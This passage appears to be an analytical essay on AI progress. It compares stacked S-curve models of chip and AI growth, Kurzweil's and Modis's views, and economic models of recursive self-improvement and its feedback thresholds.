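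On average, the ceiling rose 13.7-fold every 8.4 years. The formula for stacked waves gives a growth rate of ln(13.7)/8.4, or 0.31 a year. That is a doubling time of 27 months, which lies between the two doubling times of the exponential model. A forecaster who fitted only the first three waves would have seen a plateau in the 1980s, but density then rose another 3,000-fold. However, the gaps between waves did not shrink, so this history resembles exponential growth, with no sign of a date at which density becomes infinite.

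Burg and Ausubel conclude, more cautiously, that their results cast doubt on simple exponential growth. In what they call a speculative leap, they also fitted one large S-curve to the midpoints of the six waves, which suggested that transistor density might level off after one or two more. At least one more wave seems to have come since. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre, 11 times the sixth wave's ceiling. The comparison is rough because the H100 is a different kind of chip from a different manufacturer.

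The six waves are less certain than the overall rise. Fitting six logistic curves takes 18 parameters, and there are at most 55 yearly values to fit. The procedure used to find the waves also favoured flat stretches of several years. Some of the steps may simply reflect when products were launched, as in the records that Sood and colleagues used.

Chips also had an advantage that AI may lack. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the cost of reading DNA, likewise treats Moore's law as several S-curves added together, and points out that the chip industry used the law to plan its research. Companies that expect a successor technology and fund it in advance are more likely to have it on time. But doing this became expensive. The paper also cites Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so it quadruples over the average gap between waves.

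### Kurzweil and Modis

Ray Kurzweil based his forecast of a singularity in 2045 partly on stacked S-curves. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he tracked how much computation a fixed sum of money bought across five successive technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. As each neared its limits, another took over. By his figures, the time this amount took to double fell from three years at the start of the twentieth century to about one year at the end. He attributed the acceleration to feedback, in which people use the products of one stage to create the next. He also estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade.

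Even if shifts become twice as frequent every ten years, only a finite number happen before any given date, so growth is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Kurzweil's definition of the singularity allows for this. His strongest evidence has also weakened. Leading AI chips have recently delivered roughly a third more computing per dollar each year, a rate that takes more than two years to double it.

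Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another but expects the sequence itself to flatten. In a 2002 article, he assembled 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all were equally important and used the time between them to measure how fast complexity was growing. An exponential and a logistic curve both fit the data, and he preferred the logistic, partly for common-sense reasons. The logistic curve implied that the rate of change had already reached its maximum and that the universe is about halfway through its life. Kurzweil used the same milestones as evidence of acceleration.

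The milestones cannot settle the matter. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, which makes recent milestones look closer together, and a single missing or extra milestone in the last century would change the end of the curve. Modis also had little independent reason to expect a ceiling. When he asked Marchetti whether anything that grows will fit a logistic, Marchetti answered that anything with a beginning and an end will, but Modis and Kurzweil disagreed about whether change has an end.

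Both men can therefore accept every wave that Jin and colleagues fitted. They disagree about the larger curve that the waves form. Burg and Ausubel's six points show how hard that curve is to identify, even with twice as many waves.

### A model in which AI does the research

In the three-wave model, the date of each wave is fixed, so a higher third wave cannot make a fourth arrive sooner. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the opposite assumption, that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

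Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this assumption in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper describes what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Progress would then have to come from software, which here includes training methods, data and model design. Improvements would let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each new improvement would be harder to find than the last.

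In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If those two doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each is 75% as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8 months. This is the same sum as for waves with shrinking gaps, but here the gaps shrink because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed grows by only half.

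If software doubles v times whenever the total research done so far doubles, each software doubling takes 2^(1/v − 1) times as long as the one before.

| v | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 32-fold improvement in ten months, then slower |
| 1 | 1 | Doubles every month |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | Infinite after 5.6 months |
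| 3 | 0.63 | Infinite after 2.7 months |

In reality, physical limits would stop growth before it became infinite. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and between 0.8 and 3.5 for four other kinds of software. Most are above 1, so Forethought thinks a software explosion is plausible.

The estimates probably overstate the case. They measure research effort by the number of researchers, but those researchers also gained far more computing power during those years. Some of the progress credited to people must have come from the extra chips, whereas the scenario assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed. Forethought acknowledges that a fixed supply would limit experiments and that training each new model takes time, but it expects more efficient methods to ease both problems.

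### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

A group of economists tried to measure the feedback while people still do much of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capability grows faster and faster even when the number of human researchers and the computing used for training stay fixed. In their basic model, this happens when the product of three responses exceeds 1:

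(algorithms to research) × (research to capability) × (capability to algorithms) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. They measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so one point on the index counts as a fixed proportional gain. They set the first response at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

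To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model found no clear gain in engineers' productivity, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in 2026. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The product of the three responses is then 0.56, well short of the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

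Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. In this model, an improvement leads to a second one 0.56 times as large as the first, then a third 0.32 times as large as the first, and so on. Together they add up to a finite total, about 2.3 times the original improvement.

The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure, the first response is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the gain was twofold, each point adds only 4%, which is too little on either efficiency estimate. They also expect the return per point to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

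The laboratories publish several figures on automated research, but none measures the middle response directly.

| Figure reported | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic) | Staff members' own estimates of how much Claude raises their productivity |
| 8-fold (Anthropic) | Rise in lines of code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 |
| 64% (Anthropic) | How often Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions; Claude models from 2025 managed 50% |
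| 100-fold (OpenAI) | Rise over six months in the share of research computing that went to running AI models for internal coding |

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because AI can write longer programs without making better discoveries. The share that rose 100-fold at OpenAI must have started at 1% or less, since a share cannot exceed 100%. Still, the figures show that AI has become a substantial part of research work, which was not true when Jin and colleagues' data ended.

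Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement, also differs from the economists' condition. In the economists' model, acceleration could become self-sustaining while people were still involved, or could fade even after full automation if ideas became hard enough to find. An explosion could therefore begin before a laboratory announced full automation, or never follow the announcement.

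### Feedback that produces another S-curve

Strong feedback does not have to last. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training has two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, but improving that step further barely reduces the cost. The feedback produces an S-curve, in which progress speeds up and then levels off.

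*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies a similar limit to a whole paradigm. It defines a ratio R, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research becomes harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effects die away if R is below 1. As capability approaches the paradigm's limit, research becomes ever harder and R falls towards zero. A new paradigm raises the limit and R can jump above 1 again, so in this model feedback and successive S-curves are part of the same process.

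A ceiling also does not make the rise slow. Burtsev sets the paradigm's limit at 1, human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Strength of feedback | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Burtsev chose these values for illustration and set the 24 years to match a survey of experts, so the dates are not forecasts. But growth approaches the same ceiling in every row. In the last row, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less than six months and then levels off. That would meet Jin and colleagues' definition of a singularity, which is AI comprehensively surpassing people.

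The start of such a process might be too slow to notice. With Burtsev's starting values, an R of 1.1 and a delay of six months before improvements feed back into research, a small gain would take almost 90 years to double. The straight line on the ECI therefore does not show that R is below 1. Companies can also speed up progress by buying more chips, so a steeper line would not show that R is above 1. This makes METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic weaker evidence of self-amplifying feedback, although such feedback would eventually produce faster progress too.

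Measuring one company can also miss feedback that passes between companies. If two companies each have an internal R of 0.7, and advances at each one add 0.4 at the other, their combined R is 1.1. Together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

### What data from before the feedback can show

The data from Jin and colleagues end in 2023, more than a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Even if AI had already begun to speed up AI research, Jin and colleagues could hardly have detected it. Suppose that AI made research 1% faster in 2020 and that this effect doubled every year. If faster research produced proportionally more notable systems, the speedup would have added only about 13 by the end of 2023. That is less than 2% of the total, and probably smaller than the gaps in the database. But AI would make research 64% faster in 2026 and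 128% faster in 2027.

Fitting an exponential, a logistic or a sum of six waves to the same years cannot solve this problem, because the data lack information about a cause that had barely begun to operate. They could rule out strong feedback before 2023, but they cannot show how strong the feedback will become, or whether research will get harder fast enough to cancel it.

Modis's condition of "natural circumstances" leads to the same conclusion, since he accepts that an event never seen before, such as a nuclear war, is a valid reason to doubt a forecast. AI systems that do a large share of AI research are also new. Researchers have always used computers to design better ones, so earlier waves had a weaker form of this feedback. A defender of the fit could therefore argue that automated research only continues an old trend, but would need evidence of how strongly each gain in AI speeds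 up the next. A count of systems by year does not provide that evidence.

The old curve is still useful as a baseline because it estimates what would have happened if research had continued as before. A departure from it would not be enough to show that feedback was the cause, but researchers could look for further evidence. If the number of chips and staff stopped growing and progress still sped up, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining feedback. If progress slowed as soon as spending did, the feedback would probably still be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and automated research, because outsiders cannot make this comparison without those figures.
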